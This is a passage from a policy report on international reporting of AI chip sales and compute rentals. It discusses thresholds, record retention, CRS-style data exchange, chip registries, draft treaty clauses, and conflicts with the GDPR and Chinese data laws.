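A threshold that low would be excessive for rentals. Many people rent a chip or two for an afternoon, and reporting each of them would make the important cases harder to find and expose many harmless customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest covering customers who use more than a set number of chip-hours in a quarter, but don't specify the number. Renting 758 chips for a whole quarter comes to about 1.66 million chip-hours. If that were the limit, someone could rent 10,000 chips for six days, use 1.44 million chip-hours and avoid being reported, despite having thirteen times the capacity in the November rule. It would be safer to require a report when a customer exceeds either a capacity limit or a chip-hour limit.

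Banking law offers another remedy, besides sharing information, for customers splitting rentals between providers. In the United States it is a crime to break up cash deposits to avoid a report, even if the money is legal. A similar offence for compute would let prosecutors charge customers for splitting rentals without proving where the chips went or what they ran, though they would still have to prove that the customer intended to avoid a report.

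Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as chips improve. The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, has about 5,000 TPP, and the newer B200 has about 36,000.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 | 15,830 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

Unless BIS raises the November threshold, it will cover smaller and more ordinary installations with each chip generation. A threshold set as a number of chips would instead let more computing power go unreported, since 758 B200s have more than twice the computing power of 758 H100s. Avellar and Grunewald recommend reviewing such limits periodically or tying them to a known quantity, such as the amount of compute produced each year. Tying them to production keeps the number of reports manageable, but as production grows, an amount of compute that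 once had to be reported can fall below the threshold while remaining just as dangerous. They also warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute, so no practical threshold would cover them.

Governments can avoid part of this problem by asking for raw facts. If companies report the model, number and dates, officials can later change the threshold for closer scrutiny and apply the new one to old deals. They can't do this if companies report only that a customer was "below the threshold".

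### What to keep, and for how long

An inspector needs the documents that a report summarizes. For a sale, these are the contract, invoice, transport documents and proof of arrival. For a rental, they are evidence of who owns the customer, the bills, and logs showing which machines the customer used. Avellar and Grunewald found that the general US list of records that companies must keep does not include inventory logs. An ordinary data centre could keep every record on that list and still have no current inventory of the chips in its building. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the category of approved data centres that must keep one.

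Detailed logs contain many entries but are cheap to store. If the data centre recorded the state of each of its 1,000 chips every five minutes, it would make about 105 million entries a year. At 100 bytes each, they would take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

How soon a report arrives also matters. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), American companies' exemption from the licence requirement in the five higher-risk countries depends on monthly reports. The approved data centres report twice a year. Smuggled chips have reportedly reached their buyers within weeks, so a monthly report might reach an official soon enough to help trace them, but a six-monthly report would mostly help with prosecutions.

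Most rules in related fields require companies to keep records for five years, but the period starts at different points. Under the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), crypto exchanges report their customers' trades to tax authorities.

| Rules | Minimum period | When the period starts |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | 5 years | The export, any re-export or diversion the company knows of, or the end of the transaction, whichever is latest |
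| US sanctions | 10 years | The transaction |
| US banks' records of customers' identity | 5 years | Closure of the account |
| OECD crypto-asset framework | 5 years | The end of the period for filing the report |

The date from which the retention period runs can add years to how long a record must be kept. If an exchange has until May 2027 to report a trade from January 2026, it must keep the record until at least May 2032. A bank keeps its customer's identity details while the account is open and for five years after it closes. The bank's rule is the better model for compute rentals, because a customer may renew for years on the basis of a check made at the start. Under that rule, the data centre in the example would keep its evidence on the Irish company until at least February 2033.

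Five years is less satisfactory for a sale of hardware. Suppose the distributor delivers its 125 servers in January 2027 and hears nothing more about them. Under the export rule it could destroy its file in January 2032, when the servers may still be running or just reaching the second-hand market. An official who found one of them in China that spring might have no way to trace it. Ten years would cover most of a server's useful life. The US sanctions authority set a precedent in March 2025 by moving from five years to ten, after Congress had doubled the time limit for bringing sanctions cases. The European Union's version of the crypto framework treats ten years as the maximum, to limit how long companies hold personal data. A compute rule could keep servers traceable and still limit the personal data held by deleting directors' home addresses and identity numbers after five years and keeping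 company names and serial numbers for ten.

### Inspection and correction

US export rules let companies keep digital copies instead of paper, provided that the system preserves the original image and logs every change, who made it and when. Companies must also produce their records on request, and once an agency has asked for a record, they may not destroy it without permission, even after the five-year retention period ends. But a BIS officer has no power to enter an office in Malaysia and inspect its files. The authority in the company's own country should therefore have the right to inspect them, and other governments could ask it to do so on their behalf. A foreign government could also make access to records a condition of its export licence, as the United States can, because the company then agrees to inspection in return for the chips.

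An inspector who arrives three years later needs to know that nobody has rewritten the logs. Every month, the data centre could send the authority a digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code that anyone with the full file can calculate but that reveals nothing about the contents. If someone later altered even one entry, the logs would no longer match the fingerprint. This method would not detect entries that were false from the start.

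Reporters need an easy way to fix honest mistakes. American exporters must correct an export filing as soon as they learn of an error, and compute reporters could follow the same rule. The record should keep the original entry alongside the correction. If the data centre typed 100 servers instead of 125, an official will probably see a slip if it corrected the number the next morning, but will want to know why if it made the change the day after BIS asked for some of the chips back. The shared identifier also makes it possible to tell the other party about the correction, so that it can object.

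A change in the facts needs separate treatment, because the original report was true when the company filed it. When the data centre replaces one of the four or five chips that fail each year, it should add the new serial number and retire the old one. When the Chinese group buys the Irish company, the data centre should report both the date of the purchase and the date it found out. Finding out within a week suggests that it was paying attention, but a delay of ten months would justify a look at how it checks its customers.

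### When the intermediary closes or is sold

Small resellers can shut down quickly, and one that has been diverting chips has a strong incentive to. US securities rules require a broker that gives up its business to preserve its records for the rest of the required period. Such a rule depends on someone remaining to keep the records, and a dissolved company has no staff, no office and perhaps no server. It is safer to transfer copies to others while the company is still operating. The government would already have the reports, and an outside custodian, perhaps the company's filing firm, could hold the supporting documents for a fee paid in advance.

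If another company buys the intermediary, the buyer should take over the duty to keep and correct the old records. The law would have to cover sales of assets as well as sales of shares. Otherwise a buyer could take the servers and customer contracts and leave the files in an empty company. In the running example, the Chinese group might buy the Malaysian data centre instead of the Irish customer. It would own the only detailed account of who had used the chips before the purchase, unless a custodian already held a copy.

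## How could one report serve several governments?

A sale of servers from Singapore to Malaysia concerns at least three governments, and the seller could inform them in four ways. It could file a separate report with each government. It could file once with its own government, which would pass the report to the others. It could enter the sale in an international registry, or it could hire a firm that files everywhere in a common format. Current law tends to result in separate filing. Tax authorities have passed reports to each other for about ten years, but an international registry and a firm that files everywhere are still only ideas for compute.

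### The running example by each route

Suppose both parties to each of the four deals in the running example report it, and the Irish company's parent is not in a restricted country. The chip sale concerns two governments, each of the two server sales concerns three, and the rental concerns two. If both parties filed separately with every government concerned, they would file 20 reports in total (4 + 6 + 6 + 4). If each company filed only with its home government, eight reports would be enough, and governments would send the other 12 copies to each other.

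| Route | Who receives what | Where gaps or double counts arise | What governments must agree first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reports | Each government gets its own form from both parties, 20 forms in all | A company may not know which governments have a claim, and forms may differ | Nothing, though each needs power over foreign companies |
| Report at home, then exchange | Each home government gets its own companies' reports, eight in all, and forwards 12 copies | Deals with countries outside the exchange, and two copies of each deal | Common fields, who forwards what to whom, and how quickly |
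| International registry | The registry gets one entry per deal, which both parties confirm, and governments look it up | Chips that nobody registered, and transfers that nobody entered | Who runs it, who may see what, and who pays |
| One filing firm | The firm gets each deal once and sends each government the fields it requires | Companies that use no such firm, and errors that reach every government at once | A common format, and acceptance of filings from foreign firms |

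With separate filing or exchange, Washington would receive six reports of the same 1,000 chips, and an official who added up the quantities would get 6,000. The shared transaction codes and serial numbers would show that the six reports covered three sales of the same chips.

Governments would also have to agree on which country the chips count toward. The building is in Malaysia, the customer is in Ireland, and the parent company is in a sixth country. If all three countries count the chips as their own, the world total will be 2,000 too high. A treaty that limits national holdings should probably count chips by the location of the building, because an inspector can visit it. Export officials care more about the parent company, so they need a separate total based on where it is.

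Separate filing is the only route a government can start on its own, but it requires reporters to know more than they usually do. The data centre can't report to the parent's government if it has never identified the parent. Small differences between forms also make records inconsistent. If Singapore asks for the number of servers and Malaysia asks for the number of chips, the same shipment is recorded as 125 units in one file and 1,000 in the other.

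### How automatic exchange works

The OECD's Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which governments announced in 2014, is the largest working example of reporting at home followed by exchange. It covers bank accounts and other financial assets that people hold abroad. Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, describes how it works:

1. Countries write the standard into their own law and agree to exchange data with partners.
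2. A bank works out which of its customers live abroad. If the customer is a company that mainly holds investments, the bank must also find out who really owns it.
3. Once a year, the bank reports the balance, interest, dividends and sale proceeds of each such account to its own country's tax authority.
4. That authority sends the reports to the countries where the account holders live.
5. The authorities there look for the matching taxpayers and compare the reports with their tax returns.

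Before this, a tax authority had to ask for information about a particular person and explain its suspicions. By 2022, 118 tax administrations were taking part, and the reports covered about €12.6 trillion.

A reporting system has to specify where an intermediary with offices in several countries should report. Under the Common Reporting Standard, a bank reports where it is resident, but a branch abroad reports in the country where it operates. An online crypto exchange may have weak ties to many countries, so the OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework ranks those ties, with tax residence first, followed by incorporation, place of management and regular place of business. If a country high on the list has not joined, the exchange reports in the next one that has. A company with equal ties to two countries can report in one and notify the other.

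A reporting system for compute could use a simpler rule for data centres, because each one is in only one place. The operator would report to the country where the data centre is located, even if it pays tax elsewhere. Brokers and resellers that don't own a data centre could follow the crypto ranking.

The tax rules for forwarding reports would not suit compute so well. Under them, Malaysia would send the data centre's report to Ireland, where the customer is. The United States would receive nothing, because the tax standard has no rule for sending reports to the country where the technology originated. Governments would have to add one, perhaps requiring that a copy go to the country whose export licence covers the chips.

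Forwarding reports by ownership could also alert the wrong government. If a Chinese group bought the Irish company, Malaysia might have to inform Beijing that a Chinese-owned company was renting restricted chips. Malaysia could avoid this by not exchanging compute reports with China, but China would then have little reason to share reports on its own data centres.

Chip reports would also need to reach other governments faster than tax reports do. Tax authorities generally exchange a year's data by the following September, so a report on a sale in January 2027 could take 20 months to reach another country, far too late to help find diverted chips.

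### What happened to money offshore

When governments began exchanging information about bank accounts, people moved some of their money, including to a country that had not joined the exchange. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, compared foreign-held bank deposits in tax havens with those elsewhere between 2014 and 2017. They estimate that the standard reduced deposits in the havens by about $45 billion, or 11.5%, and that deposits rose by about $55 billion in the United States, the only major economy that had not committed to the standard. Because the American increase is larger than the fall in the havens, at least some of it must have come from elsewhere. The deposit data also don't show whether the owners pay tax on the money.

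Later research used tax records to study evasion more directly. Parrinello reports an estimate that the exchange closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap. Total offshore wealth did not fall, which suggests that many people left their money where it was, but the tax office could now see it. A compute exchange might likewise leave most chips in place but let governments see who was using them.

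Denmark may be a favourable case because its tax authority uses the data well. Other countries may receive worse data or do less with it. Tax havens still report about 40% less wealth than researchers estimate they hold. A country can join an exchange and add almost nothing to it. Parrinello also cites Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues (2023), who found that strong enforcement in a haven increased the return of money to its owners' home countries by up to 73%, while weak enforcement had no detectable effect.

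People also found ways around the standard that have close parallels in compute.

- **Changing the asset.** About 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property, which the standard did not cover. Compute buyers could turn to chips just below the reporting threshold.
- **Changing the label.** A company that calls itself an active business need not have its owners reported, and the bank has to check a claim that its own client made. A cloud provider would face the same problem with a customer who claimed to run only recommender systems.
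- **Changing the reporter.** Bomare and Collin (2025) studied leaked records from an Isle of Man bank. The bank itself did not have to report 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries held there, because the duty had passed to funds, trust companies and other firms, some of which the clients controlled. A data centre should not be able to pass its duty to a company that its customer owns.

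The tax evidence is a better guide to rentals than to hardware, because chips are harder to move than bank deposits, while renters can easily switch countries. A customer who dislikes being reported in Malaysia can rent from a data centre in another country the same day, and may hardly notice the added network delay.

The United States has obtained foreign bank data without joining the CRS. Under its Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, foreign institutions report on American account holders, and the US has agreements covering 113 countries. It could try the same with compute, since foreign data centres need American chips at least as much as foreign banks need American markets. But partner countries would ask what they got in return. The CRS requires countries to supply data to receive it, and Parrinello notes that this has kept out some poorer countries that lack the staff and systems to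 comply.

The crypto framework may eventually offer a closer comparison, because it covers individual transactions as well as balances. By January 2026, 75 countries had committed to it, but they have not yet exchanged any data, so nobody can measure its effects.

### How many reports would match?

A report is of little use to a government that cannot match it to the right company. Tax administrations that shared their figures with the EU Tax Observatory, the research institute behind Parrinello's paper, could match 82% to 96% of the accounts that individuals held directly. Companies are harder to match, and authorities in Denmark and Great Britain could connect only 60% of the relevant investment-holding companies to their true owners.

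The failures matter out of proportion to their number. In data from 16 countries, companies and similar entities held 3% of the accounts but 48% of the wealth. In the chip trade, nearly every important customer is a company, so 60% may be the more realistic starting point for identifying ultimate parents.

The problem gets worse when officials have to follow chips through several deals, because they need very good records of each one. If they could match each of the running example's four deals 96% of the time, and failures were independent, they could follow the whole chain in 85% of cases. With a match rate of 82%, that falls to 45%, and with 60%, to 13%. These match rates come from tax reporting, and serial numbers should make hardware easier to match than bank accounts.

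The Chemical Weapons Convention has a closer equivalent to matching a buyer's report with a seller's. Governments declare each year how much of certain chemicals they exported to and imported from each partner country, and the treaty's secretariat compares the declarations. The two figures can differ without wrongdoing, for instance if a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, or if the two countries apply different rules to diluted mixtures. For the most dangerous chemicals, both governments must notify the secretariat 30 days before each transfer. Advance notices of single shipments are much easier to match than annual totals, and governments could use them for chips, which move in a small enough number of large lots.

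The European Union gets two reports of each derivatives trade, usually one from each party. If one party makes a mistake in the code the reports share, they appear to describe two unrelated trades. The EU now lets large financial firms report for some small clients as well as themselves, which saves the clients work but removes the independent second report. A large server builder could likewise report for a small reseller, but there would again be no independent second report.

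Common definitions matter as much as common codes. China's and Taiwan's customs figures for servers differ by a factor of 75, and exchanging the figures would not close that gap.

### A registry of chips

With an international registry, governments would not have to match most reports with each other, because both parties would confirm the same entry. When the distributor sold its 125 servers, it would enter the transfer and the data centre would confirm it, perhaps within seven days. The buyer's confirmation matters more than the seller's, because without it a seller could account for missing chips by naming a buyer that never received them.

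Sastry and colleagues suggest giving each chip a physical identifier when it is made, but they consider it an open question how to do this most cheaply without damaging the chip. One candidate is a "physically unclonable function", a sort of fingerprint that comes from tiny variations in the silicon. They think anyone would be unlikely to succeed in secretly building a factory for advanced unregistered chips, because such factories are so difficult to build. Hidden output from a known factory would be a greater worry, and inspectors could look for it by checking how much material the factory bought.

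The registry could also establish who must account for a missing chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last registered owner responsible and auditing entries at random. If 25 servers disappeared after the distributor had registered itself as their owner, the distributor would have to explain where they went, so it would want the data centre to confirm delivery promptly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adding each chip's declared purpose and place of use to its entry and having certified outsiders audit the sites. It warns that a registry without regular checks could become merely symbolic.

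A refundable deposit could give owners a reason to keep their entries current. The chip designer would pay a deposit of perhaps 5% of the chip's price, and whoever owned the chip in each of the next five years could claim a fifth of the deposit. The data centre in the running example, with US$31 million of hardware, would receive about US$310,000 a year. The deposit would hardly deter smuggling, because it would be only about US$300,000 on 25 missing servers worth US$6.1 million. But the registry could use unclaimed refunds to identify which chips to look for.

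The United States could start a registry that covers most new high-end AI chips by dealing with only two or three vendors. Convergence Analysis, a research group, estimated before the 2024 US election that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for these chips. The registry would miss chips that companies such as Google design for their own data centres. Tracking later sales would be much harder, because US law then had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a transfer between them, and Convergence Analysis expected allies to object if Washington tried. The November 2026 rule has since taken a small step in this direction by making some foreign suppliers report deliveries to American companies in five countries.

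Avellar and Grunewald doubt that anyone could trace every chip through so many intermediaries and jurisdictions, so they would trace only a random sample. Their objection is to checking the full paper trail, which a registry would not require. If every owner entered its transfers, the registry could be complete even if auditors checked only a sample.

It is much harder to register how compute is used than who owns it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a registry in which data centres give only a broad description of each job, such as its size and whether it was for training. It concludes that an operator could probably falsify these entries, for example by splitting one large training run into several small ones.

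### Reporting clauses in draft treaties

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for an international AI agreement. Seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reports on compute use, but only two would make compute providers identify their customers. Treaty drafters have mostly focused on locating chips rather than on who rents them, which is the concern of the November rule.

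The most detailed clauses come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require every member to report each cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to a central technical body. The first register would be due within 120 days and would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected. Members would update it at least every 90 days.

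Governments would also have to announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. In the running example, Singapore and Malaysia would agree with the technical body on the route, custody and receipt of the servers, and inspectors could watch the delivery. The body would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to non-members. Broken chips would stay on the register until somebody certified their destruction, so an owner could not write off working chips as scrap.

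Under the draft, the rental would need no transfer notice, because the chips would stay in the building. Inspectors there would instead check what the chips were doing, so they could detect a forbidden training run without establishing who owned the Irish company. An export official would need a further report to identify the owner.

Scher and colleagues would compare the registers with sales records from designers, server builders and distributors. International inspectors might see only samples of these records, which would protect some trade secrets. Scher and colleagues also outline a gradual start, in which the United States and China first share limited declarations and other countries later join using the same format. This could be useful even to governments that reject the proposed halt, since it requires only that they agree on a form and be willing to complete it.

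Some readers object that the threshold is much too low, since an organisation would have to declare its chips once it had a third eight-chip server. MIRI chose the figure because 16 chips would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the level at which the draft bans training. If governments wanted a registry only for export control, they could set the threshold much higher and have far fewer sites to inspect. Other readers worry that members would leave once they saw an advantage in it. The remaining members would then have a registry no more than about three months old, which would still help them find large sites.

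Taiwan would complicate any treaty, because it makes most advanced chips but many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear safeguards, where international inspectors work in Taiwan under an arrangement that also involves the United States. An exchange of compute reports would need a similar arrangement to include reports from the start of the supply chain.

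### One firm that files everywhere

A filing firm would need no treaty. The data centre would send it one complete record of the rental. From that record, the firm would report the price to Malaysia's tax authority, the customer's details to Ireland and, if the parent company were restricted, the chip count and ownership to the United States. When a government changed its form, the firm would update its software once for all its clients. Filing firms already do this for sales taxes in many places.

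Only a firm that served both the distributor and the data centre could compare their records before filing. If they used different firms, both firms would have to use the same transaction code, and the governments would still have to compare the results.

A common source also makes agreement between governments' records weaker evidence that they are correct. If the data centre entered the slower plug-in H100 instead of the version it has, the firm would send the same wrong model to every government, and the records in Malaysia and Ireland would match. Each copy should therefore name the original reporter, so that officials don't mistake copies of one statement for independent reports.

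Governments could start with this route, because every other route could use the same report format. Two countries could later exchange the same files automatically, and a registry could import them. But the firm would not give governments the legal power to demand a report, and a reseller that wanted to hide a sale would not hire one.

### When a country stays out

If both parties to every deal must report, governments can still see each deal in a chain of sales when one country does not take part. If only Singapore stayed out, the Taiwanese builder would still report selling to the distributor, and the Malaysian data centre would still report buying from it. If only Malaysia stayed out, the Irish company would still have to report renting the chips. In either case, governments would receive only one report for two of the deals, so they could not catch a false report by comparing it with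 the other party's.

If Singapore and Malaysia both stayed out of the reporting system, the sale between them would go unreported. So would any resale between two companies in the same non-participating country. This makes a group of neighbouring countries outside the system much more attractive to smugglers than the same number of scattered ones, and companies that want to avoid reports can choose where to trade.

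MIRI argues that an agreement could work without every country, because outsiders would struggle to replace their chips as these wore out or became obsolete. Members could offer outsiders access to their data centres as a reason to join. But MIRI assumes that the United States, China and their close allies are all members. Without China, the outsiders would include a country with its own chip designers and factories. A Chinese company could make a chip, sell it and rent it out at home without dealing with any foreign intermediary.

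Members would still see some of this activity. If a Chinese company installed Chinese-made chips in Malaysia, a Malaysian report could cover them as long as the law applied to AI chips of any origin. For production inside China, members could add up their own companies' sales of chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in quantity, to estimate roughly what Chinese factories could make. The estimate would become less accurate as China produced more of its own supplies.

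Public information already shows who owns much of the world's stock of advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder, and Epoch's survey of large sites covered only 15% of the chips. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, almost eight times the size of the one in the running example. Compulsory reports would therefore add the most information about smaller sites.

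A partial system could also show governments roughly how many chips go missing, a figure they now lack. Suppose members' factories report making a million chips in a year, data centres in member countries report installing 900,000, and sellers report exporting 60,000 to non-members. After allowing for chips in transit or storage, up to 40,000 would be unaccounted for. Officials would not know where those chips were, and a 2% error in the installation reports would amount to 18,000 chips, nearly half the gap. But if the gap shrank from one year to the next while the quality of the reports stayed the same, that would be better evidence of a decline in smuggling than a drop in arrests.

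## What if laws conflict or a government misuses the data?

Chinese and European laws both limit what a company may tell a foreign government, so one state can order a data centre to file a report that another forbids. Most of these conflicts arise when a government demands records directly from a company abroad, and an agreement between the governments can remove many of them. Misuse is harder to prevent, because officials who misuse a record may leave no trace.

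### What a compute record gives away

Anyone who read the rental record in the running example would learn that the Irish company is training a language model on 1,000 H100s until the end of February 2028 and paying US$2.50 per chip-hour, or about US$1.8 million a month. A rival AI developer could estimate the model's size, and a rival data centre operator would know what price to beat when the contract comes up for renewal. Records of hardware sales would show who supplies a data centre operator and how fast it is expanding, perhaps months before it tells its shareholders.

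Heim and colleagues describe the data their scheme needs as non-confidential. However, each provider knows only its own customers, while a government that received every provider's reports could compare all the AI developers in its market. Anyone who stole those reports could do the same.

A thief would value the address of a building that holds US$31 million of hardware. The people who control the Irish company might not want their home addresses and identity numbers in several countries' databases. If a defence ministry rented chips through a contractor, the report would reveal some of the ministry's computing capacity. Richardson and colleagues note that some countries deliberately underreport their computing infrastructure, especially supercomputers. A blanket exemption for military customers would encourage other customers to claim falsely that they are military, but the host government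 could certify how many chips the exemption covers without naming the user.

Even without a leak, an official could cause harm by passing a foreign company's prices to a domestic competitor, or by using a report filed for export control to decide which company to investigate for something else. Heim and colleagues also warn that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell to foreign public bodies, which may not want the US government to know what they rent.

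### When the data centre is in Europe

Suppose the data centre in the example were in Ireland, and BIS ordered it to report monthly on its customers and the people who own them. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, the order would be enforceable only if it were based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty.

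Article 48 does not ban every voluntary answer. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) set out a two-step test. The operator needs a legal basis under Article 6 for handling the data and a separate ground for sending it abroad, and a foreign order provides neither. The Board accepts the operator's own "legitimate interests" as a legal basis only in exceptional circumstances. It also rules out collecting personal data just in case the police ask for it, if the operator's own business doesn't need the data. The exceptions in Article 49 mainly cover occasional transfers rather than regular ones such as monthly reports.

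If a treaty provides only for cooperation between authorities, the operator should generally refer BIS to the Irish authority. If the operator had an American parent, BIS could instead order the parent to produce the data, and the parent would ask its Irish subsidiary for it. The Board treats the parent's request as outside Article 48, although the subsidiary would still need a lawful ground for the transfer. The article therefore obstructs American orders to European-owned operators more than orders to the American companies that run much of the world's data-centre capacity.

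The GDPR covers personal data, such as a director's date of birth, but not a chip count. Article 32 of the EU's Data Act applies a similar rule to cloud providers for non-personal data. They must prevent foreign governments' access where it would conflict with EU or national law, according to Hannes Snellman's *Unlawful international governmental access and transfer of non-personal data*. Without a treaty, a provider may still comply with a foreign government's demand if that country's legal system offers certain safeguards. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, helps providers obtain official opinions on those conditions, according to its *International governmental access to data*. It is less clear whether Article 32 protects a provider's own invoices or only the data that customers keep on its servers.

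### When China forbids what the United States orders

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored in the mainland to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Under Article 48, a company that commits a serious breach can be fined up to 5 million yuan (roughly US$750,000) and lose its business licence, according to DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). The ban would presumably cover a demand from BIS's criminal investigators, but it might not cover a routine report to BIS's licensing staff.

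Two Chinese decrees of April 2026 go further. Decree 834 restricts the collection of information about supply chains in China, and Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) warns that even ordinary questionnaires and site visits may attract scrutiny. Decree 835 lets the Ministry of Justice declare that a foreign measure exceeds the foreign country's jurisdiction, after which nobody may carry out the measure or assist with it. Foreign companies that do so may be put on a "Malicious Entity List", which can lead to frozen assets and a ban on trade with China.

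In May 2026 China used Decree 835 to block cooperation with parts of an EU subsidy investigation into Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, complained that the EU had compelled Chinese banks to supply information from inside China that was unrelated to the case. In August the justice ministry did the same over an investigation into the retailer JD.com. *State Council Decree 835*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, concludes that China was trying to limit the flow of information rather than stop the investigation. Companies can apply for an exemption, but CMS found no public example of one.

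China could use Decree 835 against the November 2026 rule next. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", which the decree is meant to counter. But a US government advisory of 30 November counted only the two EU cases under the decree, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026). The advisory warned that even audits and due diligence could bring penalties. Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026) reported the ministry's reply that its measures were defensive and that law-abiding companies had nothing to worry about, which offers little reassurance to a company that cannot obey both countries' laws.

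Suppose that a Chinese group has bought the Irish company, and that the Malaysian data centre's owner also runs a site in Shanghai. The American rule requires a licence application that names the new parent. The rental records are in Malaysia, so Article 36 doesn't cover them. But papers showing who owns the Chinese group may be in China, where its staff would need approval to send them to American investigators. Anyone the operator hired to look into the group there could also come into conflict with Decree 834. If the justice ministry declared the American rule unlawful, filing the application could count as assistance, and China could freeze the Shanghai site.

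Ending the rental isn't safe either. Morgan Lewis thinks the riskiest thing a company can now do is drop a Chinese customer to comply with foreign export controls, partly because the customer can sue. In two pending cases, a Chinese energy company is claiming about US$40 million from the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks that held up its payments under US sanctions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). An operator with no property, staff or customers in China faces much less risk. One that does business there could keep its Malaysian and Chinese operations in separate companies, although the decree's penalties can reach affiliates. Whether the law should protect an operator that must break one country's rules to obey another's is a question of liability.

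### Bank secrecy and private contracts

Section 47 of Singapore's Banking Act and section 133 of Malaysia's Financial Services Act 2013 forbid banks to disclose customer information except in listed circumstances. These laws would stop a data centre's bank from sending payment records directly to the US government, though they don't bind the data centre itself. Most US agreements on Americans' foreign accounts avoid this problem by having the bank report to its own country's tax authority, which passes the data on.

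Conflicts with contracts are easier to fix than conflicts between laws. A rental contract usually requires the data centre operator to keep the customer's affairs confidential except where the law requires disclosure. The parties can dispute whether "the law" includes a foreign country's law, so the operator should name the authorities it may report to in the contract. This clause would not override a statute that forbids the disclosure.

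### What happened when Bulgaria lost the data

Article 22 of the multilateral convention behind most automatic exchange of tax data limits the data to tax purposes, unless the country that supplied it agrees to another use and that country's law allows it. A compute agreement could similarly limit the use of its reports to export control. Malaysia would then have grounds to complain if an American trade official used its data centres' prices in a negotiation, but it would have to discover the misuse first.

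Governments also check each other's security. The OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019) explains that the Global Forum, the body that oversees the exchange, assesses each country before it may receive data and again once the exchange is running. Some countries have had to fix weaknesses before receiving any data.

These checks did not prevent a serious breach. On 15 July 2019, someone who had hacked the Bulgarian tax agency sent the media a large amount of its data, including reports from other countries. According to Tax Notes, the leak exposed about 4 million Bulgarian citizens and another 1.1 million who had died. Inland Revenue's *Bulgarian data breach information* says the leak exposed the names, addresses, birth dates and tax numbers of a small number of people with investments in New Zealand, but no financial details. The OECD stressed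 that its own transmission system had stayed secure, and the data was stolen from the agency that stored it after it arrived.

The Global Forum suspended all exchanges with Bulgaria and sent in security experts. Switzerland formally approved its own suspension that October (Angeloni, *Switzerland stops information exchange with Bulgaria*, 2019). Bulgaria then became a "non-reciprocal" country for one kind of report, on multinational companies, so it still sent these reports but received none (Diacron Group, *Interim measures for non-reciprocal status for automatic exchange of CbC reports*, 2020). A compute exchange could give countries with weak security this status from the start, though they would have less reason to join.

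Suspension doesn't protect reports that have already been shared, and it depends on someone noticing the misuse. The Bulgarian data appeared in the media, but an intelligence service that copied compute reports would have reason to keep them secret. Governments should therefore withhold the most sensitive fields from anyone who doesn't need them. For example, export officials rarely need rental prices, and tax officials don't need serial numbers.

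### Hiding part of the record

In the running example, each protection below would hide some information from foreign governments but make some check impossible or much weaker.

| Protection | What it hides | Check it disables |
|---|---|---|
| Report totals only | The companies, the site and the price | Tracing 25 missing servers or finding a restricted parent |
| Release names on a justified request | The Irish company and its parent, until an official gives a reason | Searching for restricted parents without a prior suspicion |
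| Match hashed identifiers | Entries that appear in only one government's file, if nobody can guess them | Telling a typing error from a missing chip |
| Use a neutral custodian | Everything except the discrepancies it finds | A government's own search for new patterns |

Totals can reveal information about individual companies. If Malaysia reported 40,000 chips in February and 41,000 in March, anyone who knew that one data centre had opened in between could work out its size. Statistical offices handle this by withholding totals that cover only a few companies. Totals are also too coarse to catch most diversion. If Singapore shipped 5,000 servers to Malaysia in a year and 25 went missing, the gap would be half of one per cent, which late deliveries could easily explain.

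If names were released only on request, BIS would be in the position tax authorities were in before automatic exchange. It would have to justify its suspicion of the Irish company before learning the parent's name, which is usually what would make it suspicious. Malaysian officials could instead compare the names with an American list of restricted companies and report only the matches. BIS would then depend on how well they searched, and the list might reveal whom BIS was investigating.

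Hashing turns each entry into a short code. Two governments could compare codes to find the chips on both their lists without exchanging the lists. However, anyone who has the codes can hash every possible serial number and look for matches. If serial numbers had 13 digits, there would be 10 trillion possibilities. A fast graphics processor can test around 10 billion a second, so it would finish in about 17 minutes. If the first six digits gave a known model and production date, testing the remaining 10 million possibilities would take about a millisecond. Company names can be recovered the same way, because public registers list them.

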